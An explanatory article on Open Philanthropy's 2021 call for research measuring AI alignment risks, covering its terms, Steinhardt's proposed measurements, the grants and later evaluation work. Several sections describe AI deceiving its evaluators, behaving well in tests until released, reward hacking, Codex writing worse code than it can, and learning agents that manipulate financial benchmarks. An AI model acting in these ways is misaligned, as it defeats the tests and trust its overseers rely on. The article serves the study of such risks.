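# "Measuring and forecasting risks": Open Philanthropy's 2021 call for AI alignment research

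## What was the 2021 call, and why did it ask for measurements?

"Measuring and forecasting risks" is a call for research proposals on artificial intelligence (AI) safety that the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy issued in October 2021. Its author, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, wanted reproducible measurements of how AI systems might go wrong as they grow more capable. The call was part of a larger request for proposals on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that reliably try to do what their designers intended, even when the systems are more capable than the designers.

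Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). It changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, so documents from 2021 carry the older name. In the announcement, Coefficient Giving (2025) said it had supported AI safety since 2015 and had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion across all causes.

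### The request and its terms

Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*, by Nick Beckstead and Asya Bergal, was open to anyone, whether in a university, in a company or working alone. Applicants could ask for up to $1 million over up to two years. Their projects had to concern deep learning, the method in which large neural networks learn from data by adjusting very many internal numbers, and had to fit one of four directions:

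- measuring and forecasting risks
- techniques for enhancing human feedback, for tasks that people find hard to judge
- interpretability, the study of what a neural network computes internally
- truthful and honest AI

Proposals were due on 10 January 2022, but Open Philanthropy later extended the deadline to 17 January. Each applicant had to describe the project, the hoped-for result, and how that result would make a catastrophe less likely. The last part could be short, but Open Philanthropy warned that it would be examined critically. Successful applicants would have to submit a three-page progress report every six months.

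Open Philanthropy had not settled on this format for the long term. In August 2021 it shared a draft of the *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers in the field, and in a reply there it called the request "an experiment for us". The draft offered less money and set an earlier deadline than the final version, but allowed much longer proposals.

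| | Draft, August 2021 | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Largest grant | $750,000 | $1 million |
| Deadline | 1 December 2021 | 10 January 2022, then 17 January |
| Project description | up to 10 pages | 2 to 5 pages |
| Final decisions expected | early March | late March |

Copies of the call differ on who wrote it. *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP* (2021), a collection on the forum LessWrong, lists Bergal (as "abergal"), Beckstead and Steinhardt beside it. The document's own byline is "By Jacob Steinhardt, with input from Beth Barnes", and Steinhardt said elsewhere that he wrote it as part of his work for Open Philanthropy. The forum names probably show who posted the text, since Bergal and Beckstead appear beside all four directions.

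Barnes probably contributed mostly to the part on intent misalignment, which is when a model gives a worse answer than it could, even though it can understand the request. The call refers readers to her post *Call for research on evaluating alignment (funding + advice available)* for more on that subject. The post gives a very similar definition, which she and her co-authors had used in a paper on Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model.

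### Four ways that human feedback could fail

Beckstead and Bergal explained the worry behind the request, cautioning that their view might not represent Open Philanthropy as a whole. They thought it plausible that later this century AI systems would do the vast majority of productive work more cheaply than people. Such systems might acquire objectives nobody wanted and pursue power to achieve them, until humans had lost most or all influence over the future. If systems with doubtful objectives were cheaper or quicker to build than trustworthy ones, companies and armies would have reasons to use them anyway.

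One way to give a neural network good objectives is to train it on people's judgements of its behaviour. Beckstead and Bergal listed four ways this could fail.

Inadequate feedback arises when a behaviour is too complex, or its consequences too slow to appear, for people to judge it well. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, mentioned the example of a translation system when he summarised the request in the Alignment Newsletter Podcast's *Alignment Newsletter #168* (2021). If a model translates into English from a language its raters do not know, they can tell whether the English reads smoothly but not whether it matches the original, so training may reward fluent mistranslation.

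A system that deceives its evaluators has a detailed picture of the people judging it and deliberately produces bad work that looks good to them. The nearest example in Steinhardt's *Measuring and forecasting risks* involves rushed workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. A model they supervise might learn to produce bad outputs that they miss but a more careful person would catch. This is milder than the deception Beckstead and Bergal had in mind, because a model can learn what hurried people overlook without intending to mislead them.

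In competent misgeneralization, the feedback is good and the system behaves well throughout training, but in a new situation it keeps its abilities and pursues the wrong objective. Steinhardt gave no concrete example, but one would be a robot that learns to carry parcels to the exit in warehouses where the exit is always on the north wall. In a building with its exit on the south wall, the robot still lifts and steers well, but it stacks the parcels against the north wall. The change of building is an example of a distribution shift, which is a difference between the situations in which a model was trained and those in which people use or test it.

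The last failure, deceptive misgeneralization, is the hardest to detect by testing. The system behaves well in training because that is its best route to release, after which it can pursue its real objective more effectively. Beckstead and Bergal illustrated this with a passage from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom imagines developers who keep an AI in a closed test environment and release it only if it behaves in a friendly and cooperative way. A sufficiently intelligent unfriendly AI would see the advantage of passing and behave that way too, so developers couldn't use the test to tell it from a friendly one.

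The August draft had the two kinds of deception as sub-headings under inadequate feedback and competent misgeneralization. The final version listed each separately and kept the remark that both kinds may pose special difficulties because the system works against its designers.

The call also refers repeatedly to reward models and objective hacking. A reward model learns from people's judgements to score another model's outputs, and developers then train the other model to get high scores. Steinhardt expected future systems to depend on reward models, because human values are too complex for programmers to write down. Objective hacking, also known as reward hacking, happens when the model being trained finds outputs that score well but that its designers did not intend or want. For instance, if raters tend to favour confident prose, a model can raise its score by sounding sure of itself. Beckstead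 and Bergal counted such hacking as a form of inadequate feedback.

### The case for measurement

Steinhardt asked for measurements mainly because researchers had not yet put many of the most important risks into a testable form. He defined a measurement as any reproducible quantity connected with the phenomenon of interest, which excludes thought experiments and single anecdotes. A researcher who wants to measure deception has to decide what counts as deception, and others can then repeat the work or dispute the definition.

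In a companion post, Steinhardt argued that few people want to build harmful AI, but nobody knew how large the risks were or what shape they would take, and people are more likely to work on a risk once it has been made concrete. He added that published measurements can create political pressure when a developer does not care about the harm. The call adds that developers have a commercial reason to invest in safety if customers and regulators can compare systems on safety and hold them to a standard. Barnes similarly expected, in her own post, that clear metrics would push AI laboratories to compete on alignment.

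Steinhardt also wanted to persuade sceptical colleagues. In 2021, deception by AI systems and extreme forms of reward hacking seemed speculative to a typical machine-learning researcher. Steinhardt thought such researchers were wrong to dismiss these risks confidently, but doubted that better conceptual arguments would persuade them. He thought it would be more convincing to produce the behaviour systematically and show that it grows with model size. Beckstead and Bergal likewise hoped that this research direction would yield "stronger arguments for worrying about certain risks" and help them decide which research to support next.

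The Codex paper already contained a measurement of this kind, for a worry that had been mostly theoretical. As Shah summarised in an earlier issue of the Alignment Newsletter, the researchers gave the model code with subtle bugs and asked it to continue. Codex tended to write more buggy code even though it could do better, and the gap between its good and bad performance widened as the models got larger.

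The finding did not settle the argument by itself. One reader objected to the word "misalignment", arguing that a model trained to predict the likeliest next piece of text is doing its job when it follows bugs with bugs. Shah answered that he cared whether the model solved his problem, whatever it had been trained to do. Both worked from the same finding, and it took a conceptual argument before the reader accepted the word. They were also already interested in alignment, so the exchange is little evidence of what would persuade the outsiders Steinhardt hoped to reach.

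Before the call, Steinhardt had argued in an essay, summarised in the same newsletter issue, that machine learning neglects measurement. He gave the example of X-ray crystallography, a technique for working out the structure of molecules, which helped molecular biology advance quickly. Independent measurements also constrain one another, which makes an error in a theory more likely to show. In the companion post, he gave a personal estimate, not a budget, that the area could absorb $10 million or more in high-quality projects, equivalent to at least ten grants of the largest size on offer.

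### Can researchers measure a risk before it arrives?

Steinhardt himself addressed the objection that the worst outcomes may give no warning, leaving nothing to measure until it is too late. For example, reward hacking might stay manageable until systems become clever enough to fool people consistently. A system might also follow human wishes while people could switch it off, then stop once it had gathered enough resources to stop them from doing so. More generally, societies have a poor record of foreseeing rare disasters.

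He replied to the two worries about AI that researchers can create similar situations now. They can study an ordinary model that fools a hurried judge, even though they cannot yet study a system that fools every human judge. By varying the judges' time or pay, they can measure how much more care it takes to supervise a stronger model. This is a good proxy for a gap in ability between model and supervisor, but it depends on a more careful person who can identify the bad outputs afterwards. In the situation people fear, there may be no such person. The experiment also does not reproduce a system that behaves well because it is waiting for an opportunity to misbehave.

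He also replied that measuring something does not require assuming that its trend will continue. He cited work on "grokking", in which a neural network suddenly learns to generalise correctly after many training steps, and a study in which agents abruptly began to hack their reward. Such measurements show that sudden changes happen and can warn people that a reassuring trend is unreliable, but they do not predict when the next change will come.

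On rare disasters in general, he offered two cases from outside AI. The first was the 2008 financial crisis. By December 2005, American subprime mortgages only six months old already had unusually high rates of missed payments. These signs could be measured years ahead, which counts against the claim that such events are invisible beforehand. But the figures did not prevent the crisis, so the case supports measurement as a source of warnings but is much weaker evidence that anybody will act on them. A missed payment is also hard to hide from the lender, whereas the AI system in the second worry would be hiding what researchers wanted to count.

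His other case was the 2016 American presidential election, when most polls showed a close race while most pundits had dismissed Donald Trump's chances. Steinhardt claimed only that the systematic method did better than expert opinion here. Pollsters can correct their methods against past elections, though, while there are no past AI takeovers to calibrate against. Steinhardt described measurement's better record as his impression and said he did not think measurement was a panacea.

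### What a good score would prove

In his comments on the call, Shah liked the direction and described how it might help. If researchers found a quantity that correlated closely with the risk of an existential catastrophe, developers could use it to choose the system with the lowest score. Shah thought this would reduce the risk, but it would not give him high confidence that the chosen system was safe, because a model might pursue some simple proxy for what its designers wanted and behave well in every test until it was able to do otherwise.

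This is close to Bostrom's closed test environment, and Beckstead and Bergal had put that failure on their own list, so a funder who accepted the request's premises could hardly dismiss the point. If a test catches a model deceiving people, it has found a problem, but a model that passes may be honest or may have recognised the test. This ambiguity may not matter much to a developer choosing between two systems, since it has to release one of them or neither, and some evidence is better than none. It matters a great deal for the safety standards that Steinhardt hoped measurement would make possible, if people take a pass to mean that a system is safe.

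Shah thought measurements could still contribute to high confidence, because they might reveal facts that help researchers build better theories, which might then rule out the hidden failure. He also valued them as evidence for people who distrust conceptual arguments, which was Steinhardt's own reason for wanting them. Of the four directions, he thought interpretability had the most obvious route to impact, since someone who understands the algorithm a network is running is more likely to catch a problem the network is actively concealing.

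Steinhardt's idea of measurement allows for more than testing a model on inputs and outputs. In the companion post, he compared such testing to studying an animal only by its behaviour, which is useful but incomplete. Researchers could also visualise what parts of a network respond to, trace the influence of particular training data, or randomise and combine networks to see what changes. He judged these methods less mature than ordinary tests and thought researchers first needed to better understand their strengths and limitations.

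## What did the call ask researchers to measure, and how would it judge proposals?

Steinhardt's definition of measurement covers many kinds of reproducible quantity. The most familiar is accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. Another is probing accuracy, or how well a simple classifier can recover information from a network's internal activity. A measurement can also be a whole curve, such as the plots of accuracy against network width that researchers had used to study "double descent", in which performance improves, gets worse and then improves again as networks grow.

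Subjective qualities, such as how helpful an answer is, can count too if researchers employ people to rate them. If twenty people rate the same answers, for example, another team can repeat the exercise and compare the averages.

Steinhardt did not count anecdotes, thought experiments, theorems or methods for improving performance as measurements. If a training technique halved reward hacking, the measurement would be the test that showed the reduction rather than the technique itself.

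He then listed five topics. Four concern problems that could get worse as AI systems become more capable, and the fifth concerns unexpected capabilities.

### How much feedback, and how careful?

Reward models are often imperfect, and early evidence suggested that developers need to keep updating them with new human judgements. Steinhardt wanted to know how quickly the number of judgements needed grows as tasks get harder. He suggested building a series of increasingly complex benchmarks. Researchers could define complexity by the size of network needed to do well or by the number of actions available to the system. At each level, they would add feedback until the system reliably achieved outcomes that people approved of, and record how much feedback that took.

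The answer would show whether human feedback remains practical as tasks grow. If the number of judgements needed doubles whenever the number of available actions doubles, labelling costs grow in proportion to the number of actions. If it quadruples instead, a task with 1,000 times as many actions needs about a million times as many judgements, and developers would have to find another source of feedback.

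A related experiment would vary the errors in the reward model and the ability of the system that trains against it, then measure how much the system loses according to the true reward. If more capable systems amplify small errors, a reward model that is good enough today may fail with the next generation. The experiment requires a task whose true reward researchers know, such as a game with a score that they hide during training. This requirement is in tension with Steinhardt's wish for realistic settings, where usually nobody can write down the true reward.

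The second topic, objective hacking, is about the quality of feedback. In the experiment with hurried and careful judges described earlier, researchers would count the bad outputs that only the careful judges catch, and measure how much extra time or pay keeps that number steady as models improve. Supervision stays affordable if a slightly more attentive judge can steer a much more powerful model.

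Steinhardt was most concerned about reward hacking when people judge a model's outputs directly. Programmers expect a crude, hand-written objective to have loopholes. He thought loopholes in human judgement were more worrying because they give a model an incentive to deceive people, and a model that exploits them shows that it will act on that incentive.

### Generalization in unfamiliar situations

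By 2021 researchers had built many benchmarks for distribution shift, and the results looked encouraging. Models that did well on familiar data usually did well on unfamiliar data too, so larger models were generally more robust. Pre-training, the initial training on a large, broad collection of data, often closed much of the remaining gap in performance between the two.

Steinhardt gave three reasons not to rely on this. Pre-training helps if its data already resemble the new situation, which is unrealistic for extreme or highly novel events. Preliminary evidence suggested that larger models do worse on some shifts. Most of the benchmarks also tested single classifications, such as naming the object in a photograph, whereas he expected the largest risks to come from systems that carry out long, coherent courses of action.

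He therefore asked for realistic shifts that pre-training does not cover, or that hurt larger models more than smaller ones. He particularly wanted tests of systems that generate text or images, control robots or learn by trial and error. Researchers would vary the shift and the model's size and record what the system does. They would need to record its skill and its apparent objective separately, because a success rate alone would not identify competent misgeneralization. The parcel robot from earlier, for example, scores zero in the new building whether it breaks down or neatly stacks everything against the wrong wall.

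Steinhardt also wanted to know why models follow misleading cues. He suggested that gradient descent, the standard method of training a network by many small adjustments, might favour "quick fixes" over correcting the root causes of errors. For example, a classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them might fail on a cow on a beach. A quick fix would be to learn that this particular beach contains a cow, while a better correction would be to learn the animal's shape. Researchers could compare training methods by how often each produces the better correction.

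### Intent misalignment and the alignment gap

For the fourth topic, Steinhardt drew on Barnes's August 2021 post. Barnes offered funding, and advice from herself and William Saunders, to people who would test existing models for misalignment. She thought the work required little experience in machine learning or programming.

The definition she used comes from the Codex paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). A model is misaligned if it produces output B where the user would prefer A, and two further conditions hold:

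- The model is capable of producing A.
- It is capable of distinguishing situations where the user wants A from situations where the user wants B.

A model counts as capable of a task if researchers can get it to do the task by rewording the prompt or giving it a little extra training, as long as this draws out an existing ability rather than teaching a new one.

Steinhardt listed several signs of intent misalignment. An image generator might make better pictures when the prompt includes "use unreal engine", the name of a graphics program. A model might do better when a task is framed as text to complete than as an instruction. It might also do worse when the user writes in a dialect that was well represented in its training data. Barnes's rule was that a change to a prompt points to misalignment if it would not help a human do the task better.

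Another of Steinhardt's signs was a coding assistant that writes correct code for an expert and buggy code for a beginner. Suppose researchers give a model 100 programming tasks twice, once alongside professional-quality code and once alongside a beginner's code, and run automatic tests on the results. The scores in this table are invented.

| Case | Solved with expert prompts | Solved with novice prompts | What further checks show | Conclusion |
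|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 55 | Both prompts state the task equally clearly, and the model understands both | Intent misalignment |
| B | 55 | 55 | Neither better prompts nor light extra training raises the scores | Missing ability |
| C | 80 | 55 | Novices left out details, and adding them raises their score to 80 | Vaguer request |
| D | 80 | 55 | The model cannot work out what the novices want | Missing ability to understand |

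In case A, the model can solve at least 80 of the tasks but solves only 55 for novices. Its alignment gap, the difference between what it can do and what it does, is at least 25 points. The gap could be larger, because a better prompt might reveal more ability. In case B, the model fails 45 tasks, but this is not evidence of misalignment because nobody has shown that it could do better. Case C is not evidence of misalignment either, since a human programmer would also benefit from the missing details.

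Results are harder to classify when researchers train a model on a general format, such as following instructions, without giving it any information about the task they plan to test. If the model then improves on that task, Steinhardt thought the improvement was probably evidence that it had been misaligned before. But the training might have taught it to understand the format, which would make the original failure look more like case D. He considered it a core research challenge to find measurements that avoid this ambiguity.

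The Codex experiment most resembles case A. The researchers wrote subtly wrong solutions to 30 programming problems. They gave Codex 158 tasks, each preceded by three correct solutions, three buggy ones or none. The gap described earlier, which widened with model size, shrank only a little when they told Codex in the prompt to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs.

*Inverse Scaling* (2023) points out that larger models still wrote more correct code overall, even after buggy examples. An ordinary benchmark would have shown steady progress while the alignment gap widened, which is why Steinhardt wanted benchmarks that compare the gap itself across models.

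The evidence was stronger for the model's ability than for its understanding. Codex did write better code after good examples, but the researchers assumed, without testing, that they could easily train it to detect the instruction to write correct code. They also acknowledged in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* that the buggy examples might have confused the model. They thought this unlikely to matter much, because they had chosen bugs of a kind common in the training data, such as counting one item too many.

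Steinhardt suggested two ways to better support claims about a model's abilities. Researchers could start from an ability they had already found inside a network and count how often the model fully uses it. Or they could try to predict mistakes from the model's internal state. If a model's uncertainty reliably rises where its code contains a bug, he would take that as strong evidence that it can detect bugs. This inference needs care, because a network may contain information it cannot use when producing an answer.

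### How suddenly do new capabilities appear?

The fifth topic is how much warning people would have of a new capability. Steinhardt wanted researchers to vary model size and the amount and diversity of training data, and to record how quickly performance rises from slightly above a baseline to better than human. A capability that takes many doublings of model size to develop gives governments and companies more time to respond than one that appears within a single doubling.

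He took two examples from the paper that introduced OpenAI's language model GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). By his figures, making the model 4 times larger raised its BLEU score from 5 to 25. BLEU rates a translation from 0 to 100 by how closely its wording matches a human translation. On PhysicalQA, a test of common sense about the physical world, a model 1,750 times larger raised accuracy only from 65% to 85%. Dividing each gain by the number of doublings puts the two on a similar footing:

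- **BLEU:** 4x is 2 doublings, so the gain is 20 ÷ 2 = 10 points per doubling.
- **PhysicalQA:** 1,750x is about 10.8 doublings, so the gain is 20 ÷ 10.8, or about 1.9 points per doubling.

PhysicalQA points and BLEU points are not strictly comparable. A PhysicalQA point is one more correct answer per hundred questions, and guessing between the two options scores about 50%. BLEU measures similarity of wording and has no equivalent baseline for guessing, and a BLEU point does not correspond to a fixed number of correctly translated sentences.

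The choice of model sizes matters even more. Results in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* allow a comparison over the same sizes, measured in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Steinhardt's figures are approximate, and the paper's closest match to his translation example is French to English with 64 sample translations in the prompt.

| Increase in parameters | French to English, BLEU | Gain per doubling | PhysicalQA accuracy | Gain per doubling |
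|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million to 350 million (2.8x) | 5.0 to 25.5 | 13.8 | 64.3% to 69.4% | 3.4 |
| 350 million to 175 billion (500x) | 25.5 to 39.2 | 1.5 | 69.4% to 82.3% | 1.4 |

Steinhardt had compared the fastest part of the translation curve with the whole of the PhysicalQA curve. After the first step, both scores rose at nearly the same rate. The timing of the jump in translation also depended on the prompt. Without sample translations, the score stayed below 4 up to 1.3 billion parameters and reached 20.6 at 2.7 billion. Anyone who measures when a capability appears therefore has to specify the prompt they used.

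Two-digit addition in the same paper is a better example of what worried him. With sample sums in the prompt, the four smallest models got fewer than 5% of the answers right. Accuracy was 12% at 6.7 billion parameters, 56% at 13 billion and 100% at 175 billion. Extending the trend from the small models would not have predicted this rise.

Steinhardt wanted researchers to look for precursors, which are signs that change before a capability becomes visible. He asked whether anyone could have predicted from GPT-1 that GPT-2 would perform tasks without being shown examples. He was interested in abilities that would widen what AI systems can do, including reasoning and long-term planning, and in directly risky ones such as deception, hacking, acquiring resources and modelling their own training process.

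He also raised the possibility that gradient descent would stop being the main way AI systems learn. If a system keeps adapting while it works, and works for long enough, this adaptation could matter more than its original training. Progress might then speed up suddenly. GPT-3 already showed a mild form of learning during use. Sample translations in the prompt raised the largest model's French-to-English score from 21.2 to 39.2 without changing its parameters, while the smallest model gained only about 3 points. Researchers could track how such gains change with the model's size and how long it runs.

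Applicants could also propose other failures, but they had to argue that each one could plausibly occur in large deep-learning systems, would get worse as systems improved, and was connected to the alignment problem.

### The judging criteria

Steinhardt gave five criteria, without saying how much weight each would carry. The first was whether the approach was forward-looking. He described four levels of knowledge, each more useful for forecasting than the one before:

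1. finding any example of a phenomenon
2. investigating and characterising it systematically
3. understanding when it increases or decreases with more data, larger models or other resources
4. describing its scaling behaviour quantitatively

For the coding assistant, a single buggy answer to a beginner would reach the first level, and a controlled comparison over many tasks would reach the second. The Codex researchers reached the third by showing that the gap grows with model size. Reaching the fourth would require a formula that could estimate the size of the gap in a model that does not exist yet.

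Researchers already had formulas of this kind for language models' prediction error, which follows a power law in which each tenfold increase in computing power reduces the error by roughly the same proportion. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the trend continued with only small deviations when computing power grew another hundredfold. But the same family of models also showed the sudden improvement at addition, so a reliable formula for one quantity may be of little use for predicting another.

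"Forecasting" in the call's title means extending measured trends in this way. Steinhardt did not ask for expert surveys or forecasting panels. Open Philanthropy likewise described the aim as understanding "the trajectory of risks as systems continue to improve". Proposals did not have to reach the fourth level, because Steinhardt would judge them against what people already knew. Any systematic study of a problem known only through anecdotes would be valuable.

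The second criterion was soundness. Because every measurement captures only part of a phenomenon, applicants had to show that they had identified their measurements' limitations and tried to reduce them. The third was topicality. Proposals had to address one of the listed topics or otherwise justify their relevance to long-term safety, with a focus on large deep-learning systems.

The fourth criterion was the richness of the data. As an example, Steinhardt wrote that trends found on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, often fail to hold on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 or the much more varied ones of ImageNet. This standard was also relative, since he thought even MNIST would be valuable if no image benchmarks existed.

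The last criterion, quality of methodology, covered noise, sensitivity and controls. In the invented coding example, with 100 tasks per condition, the standard error of the difference is about 6 points if the two sets of results are independent. A gap of 5 points could therefore easily be chance, while a gap of 25 points would be well above the noise. Steinhardt also warned that some measurements do not respond to the thing they are supposed to measure. He wanted applicants to compare their results with related measures and discuss any disagreement.

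Sensitivity matters especially for null results, which he explicitly welcomed. If a team set out to study deception and found none in its experiment, he would still judge the proposal on whether it was a serious attempt to investigate an important phenomenon. But a null result is informative only if the test could have detected deception. The team could check this by training a model to deceive and seeing whether the test detects it.

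## Who was funded, and did the call influence later evaluation work?

Open Philanthropy made its grants from the 2021 request in April 2022, about three months after the extended deadline. The earliest version of its *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* lists a total of $14,459,002 for all four directions. Open Philanthropy raised the figure to $15,700,072 in March 2024 and to $16,604,737 in May 2025. Good Ventures lists the May 2025 figure on its page of the same name.

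The money grew by about 15% between the first and last versions, but the number of named recipients hardly changed:

| | Earliest version | March 2024 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring and forecasting risks | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Interpretability | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Techniques for enhancing human feedback | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Truthful and honest AI | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Other | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **All named recipients** | 24 | 23 | 24 |
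| **Total funding** | $14,459,002 | $15,700,072 | $16,604,737 |

Open Philanthropy lists David McAllester of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago and Michael Wellman of the University of Michigan as recipients for "Measuring and forecasting risks", the fewest for any direction. The lists may be incomplete, since they are introduced with "Recipients include". The earliest version also names four people without institutions, none of them under this direction, who are missing from later versions even though the total went up.

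Open Philanthropy does not give either project's title or amount there, the number of applications, or a reason for choosing so few. Two grants are far fewer than the ten or more that Steinhardt's $10 million would have paid for. The $10 million would also have been about 60% of what Open Philanthropy eventually gave under the request. But his figure was not a budget, and the number of grants also depends on who applied. Counting grants by direction probably also misses some measurement work. For example, a team working on truthful AI needs a way to measure how often its model's statements are true.

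### What McAllester and Wellman worked on

McAllester joined TTIC in 2002 as one of its first professors. According to TTIC's *Faculty Highlight*, he considers a paper on PAC-Bayesian generalization bounds his most significant. These bounds are mathematical guarantees about how well a system will do on new examples after learning from a limited set. The call was also interested in generalization, but the standard bounds assume that the new examples come from the same source as the old ones. Steinhardt wanted to know what happens when they do not, and he did not count theorems as measurements. McAllester's best-known work is therefore weak evidence of what he proposed.

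McAllester's profile does not mention the grant. TTIC's *Annual Report* lists several public agencies, the Simons Foundation and OpenAI as current research funders for 2023–24, but not Open Philanthropy. This is weak evidence about the grant, because a two-year award from April 2022 could have ended by then. McAllester retired in September 2025 and is now working on a start-up, Platonics, which plans to build a competitor to the proof-checking system Lean. In October 2026, TTIC announced that another of its researchers, Will Merrill, had received a grant to "decode AI reasoning" from the same funder, now called Coefficient Giving.

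More public information is available about Wellman's research. His group builds simulated financial markets and studies how automated traders behave in them. *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (2022), which Wellman wrote with Shearer and Rauterberg, is one example. A financial benchmark is a reference price or rate, often calculated from recent trades, that determines what other contracts pay. Someone who holds such contracts can profit overall by making losing trades that move the benchmark in their favor.

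Suppose a trader's contracts pay $50,000 for every $1 rise in the benchmark. The trader loses $2,000 by overpaying for shares, which pushes the benchmark up by 10 cents. The contracts then pay an extra $5,000, so the trader gains $3,000 overall and whoever is on the other side of the contracts loses $5,000. Shearer and Rauterberg found the same pattern. Their manipulator earned less in the market itself but significantly more from the benchmark, and the other traders' market earnings fell too.

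Some of the manipulators followed simple fixed rules, while others developed their strategy through deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error from rewards. The learning agents were trained only to maximise profit and were never instructed to manipulate anything, which makes the study a good example of objective hacking. However, the researchers had given the agent contracts that paid more when the benchmark moved, so manipulation was part of what it was rewarded for. The question of whether the agent or the reward failed is much like the earlier dispute over Codex and its buggy code.

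The research also began before the call. *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation* (2019), a paper on the same subject, appeared at a machine-learning workshop more than two years before Steinhardt's document. An award from the US National Science Foundation supported the work.

### The spoofing study

In a later study from the group, *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets* (2024), Gu, Wang and colleagues asked whether spoofing works less well in liquid markets, where people can trade large amounts quickly and cheaply. Spoofers mislead other traders about supply or demand by placing orders they intend to cancel.

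Each simulated market had 26 agents. Twelve traders ignored other agents' orders, and twelve used them to predict which prices would result in trades. The other two agents were a market maker, which continually offered both to buy and to sell, and a spoofer. The researchers created nine liquidity settings by varying how far the market maker's offers were from the asset's underlying value and how widely they were spaced. They averaged the results over 40,000 simulations.

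Whenever the spoofer entered the market, it placed a false order to buy 200 units just below the best existing offer, along with a real order to sell one unit. The traders who watched the order book took the large unfilled order as a sign that low bids were failing, so they bid more. The spoofer could then sell at a higher price.

Spoofing made money in all nine settings, but much less in the liquid ones. In liquid markets, the market maker's offers to sell undercut the spoofer and gave other traders evidence that lower prices could succeed. The most profitable asking price for a spoofer with a fixed strategy was 10 price steps above the estimated value in the most liquid market, compared with 140 in the least liquid. A spoofer that learned its asking price through reinforcement learning also earned less when liquidity was high.

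The methodology is strong by the standards of the 2021 call. Gu and colleagues ran the same markets without a spoofer as a control, and the code is public. However, the learning agent was much simpler than the systems that worried Steinhardt, and it did not discover spoofing. The researchers fixed the false order in advance and let the agent choose only the price of the real one. The benchmark study is better evidence that a system may find manipulation by itself.

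Gu and colleagues came closest to testing whether the problem grows with capability when they varied the spoofer's speed. A spoofer that could revise its orders about three times as often earned 34.5% more in the most liquid market and 12.6% more in the least liquid. A better automated trader might be faster, but the experiment does not show what a larger or more skilful learner would do.

Gu and colleagues do not credit Open Philanthropy in their manuscript, so it would be wrong to present the study as a result of the April 2022 grant. Even an acknowledgement might not show which grant supported a paper. Samuel Bowman, a recipient under the human-feedback direction, thanked Open Philanthropy for financial support in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) but did not name the grant.

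In September 2023, Wellman testified before the US Senate's banking committee about AI in finance. According to the University of Michigan's *Senate testimony*, he cited the finding that a trading algorithm could learn manipulation without being instructed to, and pointed out a gap in the law. Much of the law on market manipulation depends on intent, and it is unclear how that applies to an algorithm. The benchmark study later became a case study in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), a survey of security problems that arise when AI agents interact.

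This is roughly how Steinhardt hoped measurement would work. But the research Wellman described had started without the call, so it is better evidence for Steinhardt's reasoning than for the call's influence.

### Barnes, Steinhardt and the organisations they founded

Both people behind the call later founded organisations that test AI systems. Barnes started ARC Evals, a team within the non-profit Alignment Research Center. The team became independent in late 2023 and took the name METR. Steinhardt co-founded Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that launched in 2024 and builds tools for understanding how AI systems behave.

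The founders of both organisations already held the relevant views before the call appeared. Barnes had offered money and advice for research on evaluating alignment two months earlier, and Steinhardt had already written about the neglect of measurement. The simplest explanation is that they wrote the call and later built the organisations because of the same convictions. Writing the call may have sharpened their plans, but showing this would require more specific evidence, such as a founder's account of how the document shaped an early project.

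The part of the call closest to Barnes's 2021 post was on intent misalignment. METR instead became best known for measuring what models can do on their own, which is closer to Steinhardt's questions about new capabilities.

Steinhardt's academic research is just as hard to trace to the call, because Open Philanthropy supported it separately. In December 2019 it recommended $1,111,000 over three years for work he led at the University of California, Berkeley, so he was already a grantee when he wrote the call. According to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)*, he would use the money to fund students working on robustness and on how AI systems learn human values, among other subjects. Open Philanthropy also recommended a separate grant of $100,000 to run his laboratory. Either grant may explain an acknowledgment of Open Philanthropy in the laboratory's papers.

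### What Open Philanthropy asked for later

In November 2023 Open Philanthropy opened two new calls. One was for benchmarks that test agents built on language models, meaning systems that pursue a complex goal over many steps with little supervision. The other was for research on the real-world impacts of language-model systems. The benchmark call fit Steinhardt's concern about systems that act over many steps. It covered a narrower range of systems than the 2021 call and asked for difficult practical tasks instead of measurements of particular alignment failures.

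The results of the benchmark call are much easier to document. In a later call, Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* on improving capability evaluations (2025), it named two benchmarks that the 2023 money had paid for:

- **LAB-Bench** tests skills used in biological research, such as designing protocols and reasoning about tables and figures.
- **Cybench** is a set of multi-step computer-security challenges, the hardest of which take people days to solve.

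The British and American governments' AI safety institutes used both of them to test Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In this case, the public record connects a call to a funded product and a named user. It contains no comparable connection for the 2021 measurement grants.

The 2025 call itself has a good deal in common with Steinhardt's. In 2021 he listed some capabilities that would be risky in themselves, and nearly all of them have a close equivalent among the priorities of 2025:

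| Steinhardt's example in 2021 | Closest priority in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Deception | Scheming and persuasion |
| Hacking | Cyberattacks, from the first stage to the last |
| Acquiring resources | Mastering unfamiliar, competitive environments, including acquiring resources in the real world |
| Modelling their own training process | Situational awareness, or a model's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in |
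| No direct equivalent | Automating AI research and development |

The 2025 call also invited research on how capabilities change with model size and computing power, and on whether cheap tests can predict the results of expensive ones.

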